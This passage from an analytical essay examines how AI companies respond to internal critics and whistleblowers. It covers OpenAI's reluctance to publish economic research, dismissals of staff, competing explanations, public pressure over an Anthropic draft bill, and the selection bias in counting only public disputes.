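A company can also limit criticism without penalising anyone, by not publishing it. In December 2025 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy. Four anonymous sources told *Wired* that the change had contributed to the departure of at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces the report's main claims.

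One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* reports that soon afterwards Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, sent a memo saying that OpenAI should "build solutions" as well as publish research on hard subjects. He did not tell staff to avoid those subjects. He argued that because OpenAI was the "leading actor" in bringing AI into the world, people expected it to take responsibility for the results. The company told *Wired* that it had only widened the team's scope and that its research covered disruption as well as benefits.

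Kwon was right that a company should try to fix the problems it causes, but it can do that and still publish the evidence. If OpenAI was holding back unfavourable results, legislators would be planning for job losses with findings selected by a company that benefits from optimism. Four sources and a farewell message make it plausible that OpenAI was doing so. A finished paper that managers had blocked, with their comments, would be much stronger evidence. Reuters had such evidence in 2020, when it reported on Google's review of sensitive papers.

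This kind of control is hard for outsiders to see. A researcher whose paper never appears has not lost a job and may have no grounds for complaint, since an employer can normally decide what to publish. The warning has less effect, which means a smaller V in the model.

### Punishment, secrecy or self-interest

People explain these disputes in three main ways. They say developers punish criticism, developers enforce confidentiality rules that critics happen to break, or critics profit from alarm.

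If developers generally punished criticism, open critics should lose their jobs more often than similar colleagues who keep quiet. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, sees OpenAI's latest dismissals as evidence that it is dangerous to let companies supervise themselves. He is not neutral, because he works for AIWI, which supports whistleblowers. The table can't show how common punishment is because it leaves out most critics who kept their jobs. Of the many OpenAI employees who signed the July 2026 letter, only Wang is known to have lost her job afterwards. Joshua Achiam and Evan Hubinger also kept their jobs after criticising their employers in public.

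The confidentiality explanation fits those people better, because they gave opinions and revealed few if any secrets. It also matches the reason companies gave in six of the nine job losses. But it does not explain why OpenAI's exit terms banned criticism based on public facts, or why the company demanded documents about a state bill from non-profits that had no duty to keep its secrets. Gebru's managers had approved her paper before they ordered her to withdraw it, and Devin Kim says he raised his concerns inside xAI.

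A company may dismiss someone for a leak to protect its secrets, to punish criticism, or both. If it dismisses people who leak good news about a coming product as readily as people who leak bad test results, it is probably protecting its secrets. Companies don't publish the records needed to make this comparison.

OpenAI seems to put a lot of effort into finding leaks of all kinds. AIWI cites a February 2026 report, based on one anonymous source, that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages and documents. Staff could reportedly give it a news article and get a list of who had seen the information in it. A company has a legitimate reason to protect its designs, but the same tool would also find someone who told a reporter about a hidden danger. Employees who know about the tool should therefore expect a higher chance of being punished for speaking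 up.

On the whole, the insiders in the table gave up or risked more than they could have expected to gain, though the idea that critics profit from alarm has some support. Coxon reached a very large audience, Gebru raised money for a new institute, and Kim became president of a non-profit. Employees who join a rival company also have a financial reason to criticise the old one. But in Beri and Baker's sample, whistleblowing helped the careers of 17–30% of people, fewer than it harmed, and Dyck and colleagues concluded that reputation was generally a weak incentive. Personal gain better explains criticism from some organisations and commentators, who can attract donations or readers by sounding alarmed and have no job at the company to lose.

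Confidentiality therefore explains more of the cases in the table than either of the other explanations, but the main evidence for it is what the companies say. The exit terms are the clearest evidence of an attempt to prevent criticism itself, because OpenAI put the restriction in writing.

### Does pressure work?

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, has argued that public pressure on AI companies works well for the small effort people have put into it. Rob Wiblin, who made the case on its podcast, gives two reasons. The first is that many people at the companies want to do the right thing. The second is that the companies fear their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. This second reason is an example of Hirschman's point that the threat of exit strengthens voice. Wiblin adds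 that AI is moving too fast to wait for legislation.

His example from autumn 2026 is a leaked federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. Under the bill, only the Commerce Secretary could have asked for an order to stop training a dangerous model, and only from one federal court in Washington. The government would have had to prove an imminent risk and show that no milder measure would work. Each order would have expired after 45 days. The bill would also have overridden most state laws on AI safety.

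After heavy criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on state laws, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted that the company could have handled the matter better. But according to Wiblin, the promised changes would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but would not let them stop a company from training a model. Wiblin accepts that Anthropic had some reason to be wary of giving a hostile administration broad powers over it, but he thinks the company could have let state attorneys general apply to the court as well.

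The pressure led to a concession within weeks, though not on the question Wiblin cares about most. The results in the table are similar. Companies quickly make changes that do little harm to their business, such as revising a contract term or a list of blocked prompts. They have been much slower to accept limits on training, which could make them lose their lead.

Staff pressure has at least reached executives. In September 2026, Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, two people who attended the meeting told The Irish Times. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public and feared that an agreement to slow down might break competition law. In late November, researchers at both companies were still accusing managers of putting the AI race ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI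 models may be too powerful*, which cites Axios.

### Cases that never become public

The table includes only disputes that became public, so it is a poor guide to what usually happens. It omits cases where an engineer told her manager about a fault and the manager fixed it, and cases where an engineer decided to say nothing.

Suppose 100 employees raise concerns. Managers fix 70 of the problems and ignore 20, without punishing anyone. The other ten employees go public, and six of them lose their jobs. Someone who studied only the public cases would conclude that 60% of critics lose their jobs, when the true figure is 6%.

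But the 6% would also be misleading if another 50 employees had kept quiet because they expected, perhaps correctly, to be dismissed, since it would not show how many people the danger had deterred. Leaving out the quietly settled cases, by contrast, makes speaking up look more dangerous than it is.

For the same reason, nobody can rank companies by counting their cases. A company that had frightened everyone into silence would be missing from the table. OpenAI appears in more than half the rows. It may treat critics worse than its rivals do, but it also attracts more reporters, and its staff may be more willing to talk.

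The evidence that pressure works has a similar weakness. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only whistleblowers who succeeded in exposing something. People tend to remember the campaigns that changed a policy, so a list of well-known successes makes the success rate look higher than it is.

Better data would have to come from inside the companies. AIWI reports that three-quarters of SEC award recipients first tried to deal with the problem internally, so most cases probably begin at this stage, for which data is missing. In 2025 AIWI asked AI companies to publish how many reports they received, how those reports ended and how many people complained of retaliation. None of the major developers did so then. Anthropic has since followed OpenAI in publishing its whistleblowing policy, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, but a policy doesn't include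 those figures.

A survey can reach people who never spoke up. AIWI and Coventry University designed an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, with questions about what stops people from raising concerns. AIWI says it verifies respondents partly by asking about details only an insider would know. The results do not appear to have come out yet. People with a grievance may be more likely to answer and frightened people less likely, so the survey will not give an exact rate.
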